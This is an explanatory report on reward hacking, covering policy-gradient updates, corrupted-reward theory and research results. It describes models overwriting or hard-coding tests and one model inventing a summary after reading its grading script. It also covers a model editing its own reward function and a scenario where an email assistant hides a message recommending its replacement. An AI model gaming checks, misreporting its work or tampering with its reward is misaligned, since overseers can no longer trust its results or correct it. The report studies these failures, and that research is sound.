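# Bugs and features from the agent's point of view: whether learned policies can tell intended from unintended routes to reward

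## The argument and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the software to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the people running the training did not want the behaviour that scores well, and researchers call this reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offers the explanation that a learning agent cannot tell a flaw in its reward from any other fact about its surroundings. How far this is true depends on what "tell" means and which part of the system would have to do it.

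### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the software that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, then takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward function is the procedure that computes the reward. The designer is whoever sets the task and the reward, and the intended objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

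Training pushes up the total reward over time, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the return and writes as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a faster route to the same reward is worth more. The sum has no term for how the agent earned the reward.

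During training, the agent acts, the learning algorithm uses the resulting observations, actions and rewards to update the parameters, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how this process, for robots, produces a trained policy that engineers can deploy to make decisions in real time. In deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed, and usually nobody computes a reward.

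### The boat that never finishes

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with the game's score as the reward. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

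The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

Finishing the race was the intended objective. The game's score was a proxy reward, a reward used in place of the intended objective because it is easier to compute. Racing to the finish and circling in the lagoon are both routes to reward, since both earn points. Circling is an exploit, which is a route that scores well but was not intended by the designer.

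*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward that a designer adds along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the score that came with the game, and the mistake was an assumption about what that score measured. This makes some difference to the fix, because a designer can remove a shaping reward and still have a reward for the final outcome, whereas the CoastRunners score contained no direct reward for finishing.

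### The buffer overflow

Amodei and colleagues open their discussion of reward hacking with a hypothetical agent whose reward function has a buffer overflow in its code, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The agent might get an extremely high reward by triggering the overflow. From the agent's point of view, they write, "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works", so using the overflow is as good a strategy as any other.

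By convention, the mathematics of reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from the environment, just as observations do. Amodei and colleagues note that people do not usually take this literally, because a sensor or set of transistors has to compute the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could in principle tamper with it. Taken literally, though, the convention makes a faulty line of reward code the same kind of thing as the position of a wall or the time a target needs to reappear, because all of them are regularities that affect how much reward an action brings.

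The overflow and the lagoon are different kinds of engineering failure, because the overflow is a malfunction, while the CoastRunners score worked as its programmers had written it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking roughly along this line. In some, the reward itself is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or gaps in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge, and the remedy is to fix the bugs or enforce rules that had been left implicit. *AI Finds A Way* describes the boundary as fuzzy, since reward and environment together specify the task. An overflow inside the reward code, for example, could go in either group. The 2016 argument applies to both groups because it does not depend on where the flaw is.

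### Premises and conclusion

The passage is only a few sentences long and leaves most of its reasoning unstated. One way to fill it in is this:

1. During training, the learning algorithm receives observations, the agent's actions and rewards.
2. The designer's intent is not among them. It influenced the choice of reward function, but what arrives is a number, with no note of whether the designer would have approved.
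3. Each update to the policy depends only on what the algorithm receives.
4. Therefore, when an intended and an unintended route earn the same reward, the update cannot favour the intended one on the ground that the designer intended it.

The third premise is close to a definition. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the update as

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}, r_{1:t})$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the policy's parameters after step $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ for the learning algorithm, and $o$, $a$ and $r$ for all the observations, actions and rewards so far. Intent could make a difference only by changing one of those three inputs.

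Two imaginary designers train the same agent on CoastRunners, with the same score as reward and the same random numbers. One wants a boat that wins races. The other is making a comedy and wants footage of a burning boat going round in circles. Their training records are identical, so they get identical policies, and behaviour that is an exploit for one is a success for the other. Nobody could tell from the record alone which designer wanted which behaviour.

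The argument rules out only a preference for a route because someone intended it. Circling and racing involve different observations and actions, so rewarding them strengthens different behaviour, and training may well favour whichever route the agent happens to try first or whichever earns more reward per step. The argument also doesn't imply that any given task has an exploit, or that training will find one. Early systems found their exploits "more or less by accident", according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and training then reinforced the behaviour because it scored well.

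The second premise is the most open to challenge. It seems to hold for CoastRunners, where the agent had the game and its score to go on, although a person looking at the same screen would quickly guess that the goal is to finish, because people know what races are. The premise is even less secure for a language model, because its input includes the text of the task, which may explicitly state at least part of what the designer wants. Even then, a weaker premise holds, which is that the reward does not show whether the behaviour that earned it was the behaviour the designer wanted.

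### Signal, representation and behaviour

"The agent's point of view" is a loose phrase, and it can cover three claims that people often run together.

One claim is that the reward signal does not indicate whether the route that earned it was intended. This claim is about the training data, and it is the one the premises above support.

Another claim is that the policy cannot represent intent, meaning that nothing in the trained network corresponds to what the designer wants, as distinct from what earns reward. This claim concerns what the network has learned from all sources, not only from reward.

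The remaining claim, about behaviour, is that the policy does not act on the designer's intent. When the intended route differs from the highest-reward route, the policy takes the highest-reward route, even if the network holds information about what the designer wanted.

All three claims are probably true of the CoastRunners boat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, supports the claim about representation. It argues that the agent could not have known it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played. METR infers this from what the agent lacked and cites no test of the network, but the inference would be hard to dispute.

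The claim about the signal can be true even if the claim about representation is false. A network that has learned from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins may already contain a serviceable model of what people want from a boat race or a piece of code, and training on rewards that carry no mark of intent does not have to erase it. METR found evidence of this in language models that can describe what their designers want and still take exploits.

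Whether a policy represents the intended objective also affects what a designer should do about an exploit. If the policy takes the exploit because it has no such representation, it makes sense to supply more information. OpenAI's suggestions for the boat all did this: demonstrations by human players, human evaluation of episodes, and experience of many similar games from which an agent might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. If the policy already represents the objective and takes the exploit anyway, more information about what the designer wants may change little. An observer who sees only the exploit cannot tell which is the case.

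The 2016 argument does not rule out a more hopeful possibility, that a policy might represent the designer's intent and act on it even though no reward ever marked a route as intended. The argument shows only that equal rewards will not by themselves create a preference for the intended route. If a policy starts out with that preference but the exploit earns more reward, training will tend to work against the preference.

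### What "reward hacking" covers

Amodei and colleagues say reward hacking happens when an objective function has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They replace the designer's intent with a second reward function, the true reward $\mathcal{R}$, and compare it with the proxy $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. If the true reward in CoastRunners is for finishing the race, the game's score is hackable, because switching from an ordinary race to the lagoon raises the score but stops the boat from finishing. The definition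 is useful for proofs, but someone has to specify $\mathcal{R}$, and nobody had done so for CoastRunners.

Specification gaming is a wider category than reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This includes a student who copies homework answers, and King Midas, whose food turned to gold after he was granted the golden touch he had asked for. Many writers ignore the difference in scope, and *AI Finds A Way* treats the two terms as synonyms. Rogero uses "reward hacking" very broadly, applying it to an image classifier that was trained without reinforcement learning and learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases.

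A more troublesome ambiguity is about timing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out that "reward hacking" sometimes means only exploiting rewards during training, and sometimes means exploiting any evaluation, even after training. Their experiments study models after training. In one, a model has to save answers to a set of tasks, but the file that should describe one task is empty. The information available to the model shows that an automatic check will look only for an answer in the right basic format. The researchers count the run as gaming if the model submits something that passes the check and does not mention that the description was missing.

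The model receives no reward in a test like that, or in METR's evaluations. METR still uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense, explaining in a footnote that it takes cheating on its tasks as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training, on tasks that were presumably similar. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects to using a term that assumes this training history. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function overrates it, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that someone has set it in words. A model that learns to flatter because its reward function overrates flattery is exploiting a misspecified reward without gaming a task. Models have also learned task gaming without such exploitation, from training on documents about reward hacking. The post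 also mentions speculation that accurate rewards could teach a model a general persistence that later leads it to cheat.

This report uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense that is now common. It means taking exploits, either in training, where they earn reward, or later, on tasks that resemble training. But the 2016 argument is about parameter updates, so it applies directly only to training. Once the parameters are fixed, there is no reward signal that could mark a route as intended or unintended, and whether a model takes an exploit depends on what its policy already represents and how it acts on that.

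## What a training update contains and what it leaves out

The claim that reward does not show whether a behavior was intended concerns what goes into a training update. For policy-gradient methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, the update is short enough to write out and check.

### One update, step by step

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The policy produces some behaviour and the reward function scores it. The algorithm then compares the score with a baseline, usually the average score, and moves the parameters so that the behaviour becomes more likely if it beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. In symbols,

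$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$, $R$ is the reward the action earned, $b$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the step size, a small positive number. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, is the direction in which a small parameter change most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. This direction depends on the policy and the action but not on the reward. The reward enters only through $R - b$, a single number that sets how far the parameters move and whether they move along this direction or opposite to it. For behaviour that runs over many steps, the algorithm adds up one such term per action.

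Large reasoning models learn from much the same update. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers to each question, scoring them, and giving each answer the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

in place of $R - b$. The group's own average serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts every question on the same scale. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalises drift from a reference model.) The score came from fixed rules, which checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran a program against test cases, with a further reward for correct formatting. DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

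Suppose 10 of 16 programs pass their tests, and passing earns 1. The mean is 0.625, so each passing program gets about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. A program that passes because it contains a list of the expected outputs gets the same +0.77 as a program that computes them. DeepSeek chose fixed rules for these tasks because it found neural-network scorers susceptible to reward hacking. Fixed rules avoid the flaws of a learned scorer, but they still don't distinguish listing the outputs from computing them.

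### An honest route and an exploit

In a smaller example, a policy makes a single choice between an honest route and an exploit. The honest route earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns nothing, while the exploit always earns 1. The policy initially takes the honest route with probability 0.95 and the exploit with probability 0.05. The baseline is its average reward, 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62.

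The policy here has two parameters, called logits, one for each route. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so the route with the higher logit is more likely. Each try has three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Chance | Reward minus baseline | Push on the exploit's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest route, succeeds | 0.57 | +0.38 | −0.019 |
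| Honest route, fails | 0.38 | −0.62 | +0.031 |
| Exploit | 0.05 | +0.38 | +0.361 |

The push on the honest route's logit is the same size with the opposite sign. Weighting each row by its probability gives an average push of 0.019 towards the exploit. A good part of this comes from failed tries at the honest route, which make the exploit more likely even though the policy did not take it.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact average for a one-step choice like this:

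$$\text{gradient on the logit of } a = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $r(a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward overall. For the exploit that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.019. For the honest route it is 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.62) = −0.019. With a step size of 1, it takes 32 updates of this kind for the exploit to become the more likely route.

If the designer had instead intended the route that always pays, and considered the route that pays 60% of the time a shortcut that sometimes fails, the numbers would be the same. The starting probabilities would still be 0.95 and 0.05, the average reward would still be 0.62, and the gradients would still be −0.019 and 0.019. The labels "honest" and "exploit" are for the reader's convenience and don't enter the calculation. The policy moved because one route paid more reliably than the other. If both routes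 paid every time, the average reward would be 1 and both gradients would be zero.

Ties become more interesting when the policy can also do something that fails. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set out two results about responses that earn equal reward. One concerns the end point of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At that point the policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

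where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward get multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay where they began. If one in ten of the starting model's passing answers to a question is an exploit, one in ten still is at the end. The other result concerns step-by-step training without the penalty. There, whichever of two equally paid responses is already more likely pulls further ahead, for as long as some other responses still fail.

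When the intended route and an exploit earn equal reward, training can favour the intended route if the starting model was already inclined to take it. A designer might reasonably count on this when the model's earlier training was good. But training would entrench the exploit if the model initially favoured that instead.

### What the policy never tries

If the exploit instead starts with probability zero, the average reward is 0.6. The gradient on the exploit is 0 × (1 − 0.6) = 0, and the gradient on the honest route is 1 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0. No number of updates will move the policy toward the exploit, even though the exploit earns more reward than the honest route.

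A softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice a probability of zero means the behaviour is too unlikely to appear. Mei and colleagues prove that a policy trained on exact gradients eventually converges on the action with the highest reward, wherever it starts, and that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates. But the guarantee weakens sharply if the best action is ever very unlikely, because its gradient is then very small. In the worked example, an exploit that starts at 5% needs 32 updates to become as likely as the intended route, compared with about 140 if it starts at 1% and about 1,300 if it starts at 0.1%.

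Real training also uses a finite number of samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. An exploit with a one in a hundred million chance of appearing in each answer would probably never have appeared, so the flaw in the reward function would have had no effect on the model.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behavior before reinforcement learning matters. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It received one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it could rewrite both. During training, it earned reward when the test passed. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training.

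Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then gave those six preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. These stayed in the data because they passed the test, and the researchers had kept every solution that did, which is a common way to filter such data. The six models still cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but most then learned to exploit the test, several within 100 steps. One, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time.

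The models also tended to learn the particular exploit they had seen. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test so that it always passed, while a smaller model that had found its own way to cheat, without the worked solutions, changed the puzzle's target number to match an expression it could compute. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples each time, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating start earlier. These results fit the formula, in which reward multiplies a probability that has to come from somewhere other than the reward. But Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, even though it saw the same examples. Khalifa and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in its earlier training.

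The worked example also has only one task, with its own two logits. A neural network uses the same parameters for every task, so an update made on one task changes behaviour on the others. An exploit that the policy has never tried on a given task can become likely there because it was rewarded on another.

Li and colleagues measured this in a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The network was trained on 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. The number of errors in the checker was the same throughout. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because each time the checker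 rejected an answer on one problem, that answer became less likely on all of them. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16%. The difference disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

The 16% figure is unreliable because it averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median run finished slightly below where it began. With a larger step size, all ten runs ended well above the starting level. The more dependable finding is that wrong answers survive better when more problems accept them. An exploit that works on one task in a thousand may therefore disappear without anyone fixing it, while one that works on nearly every task may spread to tasks where the model had never used it.

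### Whether the agent has a strategy

If reward acts only on behaviour that the policy has already produced, it is odd to describe the policy as seeking it. AI safety researcher Alex Turner built an influential objection on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner thinks that sufficiently capable trained agents mostly would not be reward optimizers, contrary to what many people expected, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

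Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations were active in the network at the time, which probably involved recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself. But nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to choose actions in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press it.

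Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward as strongly as for getting reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner also thinks the convergence proofs don't help the objection, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could do, since an agent that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.

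Amodei and colleagues call the buffer overflow "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward", which suggests that the agent chooses among strategies and wants reward. The CoastRunners boat didn't need to do either. It hit some targets while turning, the update made turning there more likely, and after enough repetitions it went round in circles. Its network didn't have to represent points. Read literally, "the agent's point of view" therefore attributes too much to such a system. But the claim that the reward signal doesn't distinguish intended behaviour from the rest still holds. Turner's account depends on it, since reward could hardly strengthen whatever came before it if it also made that distinction.

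Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a built-in model for predicting the results of actions. Some systems outside that limit do search for reward, and the 2016 wording describes them almost literally. An answer in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites AlphaZero, which plays board games by looking ahead and picking moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Another example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and a program returns the one a scoring model rates highest. If one of those responses exploits a flaw in the scoring model, the program treats it like any other candidate.

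A comment in the same discussion argues that the limit doesn't hold even for model-free training, because a simple algorithm can produce a policy that plans. Its example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A basic network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. The same algorithm is then used to train a network with memory on many such swaps, with its past rewards as input. Once trained, this network changes levers after a few pulls without reward, even though its parameters are fixed. The training algorithm didn't represent reward as a goal, but it produced a network that tracks which action gives reward and takes it.

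Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for it. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that early in training, reward and task completion may coincide so closely that the agent comes to want the task done, and that it might then avoid situations that would change this. Much depends on how often reward and task completion differ. If they differ only when an agent seizes control of its own reward, the agent might never discover the difference. If small differences are common, as when incomplete tests decide which programs pass, a policy that takes account of what the tests check has a steady advantage.

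In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake from agents that find unintended solutions, and argues that nearly all observed cases are of the second kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, that reward could not become a goal early in training because the agent would not yet have the concept. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

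The 2016 wording requires only that an agent choose between routes by how well they will score, whether or not it values reward for its own sake. That seems a fair description of a language model that reads its grader's code before deciding what to submit, but a poor one of the boat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give an example from the data-entry task with the empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 finds that an article it should summarise is missing, opens the grading script and then invents a summary of the right length.

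### Before and after reasoning training

In the same study, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning makes this kind of behaviour more common. They built eight settings, each with an exploit. Three involve coding, and one of these is the data-entry task. In the other two, one easy and one hard, the model gets a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output. The model counts as gaming if its program passes all of them.

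The other five settings do not involve code. A sales agent can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. A customer service agent can withhold the rating page link from angry customers. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. In the two multiple-choice settings, the prompt states that an incorrect or misaligned answer will score highly.

The researchers ran these settings on four pairs of models: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. In each pair, the second model came from the first through reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through a problem before answering. In every pair, the second model exploited its tasks more often than the first, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose in seven of the eight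 settings. It roughly quadrupled in the coding settings (up 301%) and rose by 43% in the others.

That split is roughly what we would expect from the update. All of these models trained on math and coding problems with automatic checks, so coding exploits had the most opportunity to earn reward. The rise outside coding is smaller but harder to explain by exploits that earned reward during training, at least for models that never trained on anything like a sales quota.

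The percentages don't isolate the effect of reward. Some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks, such as data entry, and a model that can't get far enough to cheat will have a low exploit rate whatever its inclinations. That would make the coding increase look larger than the change in inclination behind it. The training also included more than reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the finished R1 model had supervised training, in which it learned to reproduce example answers, both before and between its two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the OLMo pair, which had the smallest increase, the "before" model had already learned from answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, the "after" models of two other pairs. Without OLMo, the smallest increase is 56%.

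The researchers also could not examine the training runs behind the leading models they tested. They say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that earned reward in training, and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. The worked example describes the first explanation, while the second could hold even if a model had never cheated for reward. Both probably contribute, and the study gives little basis for estimating how much of the increase comes from each.

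A further experiment bears on whether these exploits are closer to the boat's habit or to a planner's choice. More time to reason might lead a model that exploits by habit to reconsider, but it should increase exploitation in a model that works out what will score well. Overall, all six models compared exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model exploited less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models fit this pattern less well, since their exploit rates with reasoning switched off were the highest or tied for the highest. The evidence leans slightly towards choice, though the answer may well vary between models, and between tasks for the same model.

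Instructions can supply some of what the reward leaves out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a line to each prompt telling the model not to use the specific exploit available. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the two programming settings, even though the line there told the model not to hard-code answers to particular tests and to report any incorrect test. The researchers expect weaker effects outside the laboratory because the people writing the instructions usually won't know which exploits exist.

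## Why reward data alone cannot reveal the intended objective

A policy-gradient update strengthens any behaviour that led to reward, including exploits. A more careful learner could treat each reward as possibly mistaken evidence of what the designer wanted, and avoid routes with suspiciously high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed that any such learner can do very little without further assumptions.

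### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Their model gives each state $s$, meaning each situation the agent can be in, a true reward $\dot R(s)$. This number measures how well the state serves the intended objective, and the agent never sees it. The agent sees the observed reward,

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. If $C_s$ returns its input unchanged, the observed reward is correct. In the boat race, the two rewards agree on most of the course, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. The model deliberately covers several kinds of fault at once, including a badly chosen reward, a broken sensor and an agent that takes over its own reward channel.

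Corruption is harder to deal with than noise because noise averages out over repeated visits, while corruption can push the reward in the same direction every time. In that case, the agent learns no more about the true reward from a thousand visits to the lagoon than from one.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects over $t$ steps than the best policy for the world it is actually in. An agent's worst-case regret over a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds is its largest regret in any of them. Their theorem takes rewards to be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and assumes that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

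$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

No agent can guarantee a regret smaller than the right-hand side, which is half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. A policy here is a rule that chooses the next action from the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, so the theorem covers every way of learning from that history.

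The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$, so good states become bad and bad states good, and its corruption function is $C_s(1 - x)$, which undoes the swap before the agent sees anything. Observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds, and the agent behaves the same way in both. If it collects true reward $G$ in the original, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and least that any policy could collect in the original. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is then $t - m$, and the two regrets add up to

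$$(M - G) + \big((t - m) - (t - G)\big) = M - m$$

$G$ cancels, so the total doesn't depend on what the agent does, and one of the two regrets must be at least half the total. Choosing the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

The paper illustrates this with a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. One hypothesis is that the shower reward is corrupt and the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. Another is that the cake reward is corrupt and the designer wants the robot to stand in the shower. A person would dismiss the second hypothesis immediately because people know what household robots are for, but the robot has only its rewards, which fit both hypotheses.

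Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. If every form of corruption is possible, observed reward has no connection with true reward, so an agent can't learn one from the other. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that anyone who hopes to do better must state an assumption about how the two are related.

### A choice between two routes

The difficulty remains even if the agent knows a lot about what might be wrong. Suppose an agent can take route 1, which shows a reward of 0.6, or route 2, which shows a reward of 1. In world A, both rewards are accurate. In world B, route 1 is still worth 0.6, but route 2 is an exploit that is really worth 0. The agent knows it is in one of these two worlds, which already rules out nearly every possibility the theorem allows.

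Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes route 2. In world A its average true reward is $q + 0.6(1 - q)$ and the best available is 1, so its regret is $0.4(1 - q)$. In world B it averages $0.6(1 - q)$ and the best available is 0.6, so its regret is $0.6q$. Always taking route 2 risks a regret of 0.6, and always taking route 1 risks 0.4. Raising $q$ reduces the regret in A and increases it in B, so the best guarantee comes where the two are equal:

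$$0.4(1 - q) = 0.6q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.4$$

The regret is then 0.24 per choice in either world, and experience does not reduce it. After 1,000 choices the agent has fallen about 240 short of the best policy for its world, and it still cannot tell which world it is in.

The agent could instead begin with a probability $p$ that it is in world B, and maximise its expected true reward. Route 2 is worth $1 - p$ on average, so the agent should take it whenever $p$ is below 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on these beliefs:

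$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid B)}{P(\text{data} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

Both worlds produce the same observed rewards, so the first factor on the right is 1 and $p$ never changes. An agent that starts with $p = 0.3$ always takes route 2, and an agent that starts with $p = 0.5$ never takes it. One of them does what the designer wanted, but only because of its initial value of $p$.

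The best guarantee is worse still when we include every world the theorem allows. Route 1 might truly be worth 1 and route 2 nothing, or the other way round, whatever rewards the agent observes. An agent that ignores its rewards and chooses by coin toss has a regret of 0.5 in both cases, and no agent can guarantee less. The largest possible regret is 1, so the best guarantee is half the maximum, which is the factor of one half in the theorem.

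### Assumptions that help

Assuming that observed reward is always close to true reward, say within 0.1, would rule out world B in the two-route example. Everitt and colleagues considered an assumption of this kind and rejected it because all their motivating examples violate it. In the lagoon and shower examples, observed reward is very high while true reward is at or near zero.

They assume instead that corruption is rare. There may be some safe states, such as the laboratory that built the agent, where the designers have made sure that rewards are correct, and at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt. This assumption is not enough by itself. Even if the agent can move about freely and high rewards are common, they construct classes of worlds with no more than two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises expected true reward does almost as badly as possible. The agent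 explores, settles on the state whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward, and stays there. In one of the possible worlds, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the long-run regret is 0.99 per step.

An agent can limit the effect of corrupt rewards by picking at random among the states that look good enough, a strategy called quantilisation. Suppose 40 states show a reward of at least 0.6 and at most two states are corrupt. A random pick from the 40 hits a corrupt state no more than 5% of the time, so the average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. An agent that always picks the highest observed reward might land on a corrupt state every time. The drawback of picking at random is that the agent passes up the best states when they are genuine, and the strategy works well only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

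It also helps if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated reward. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt, meaning that what the agent learns there may be wrong. If the agent learns the rewards of both states from each of them, and both times gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second cannot rule out that both are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

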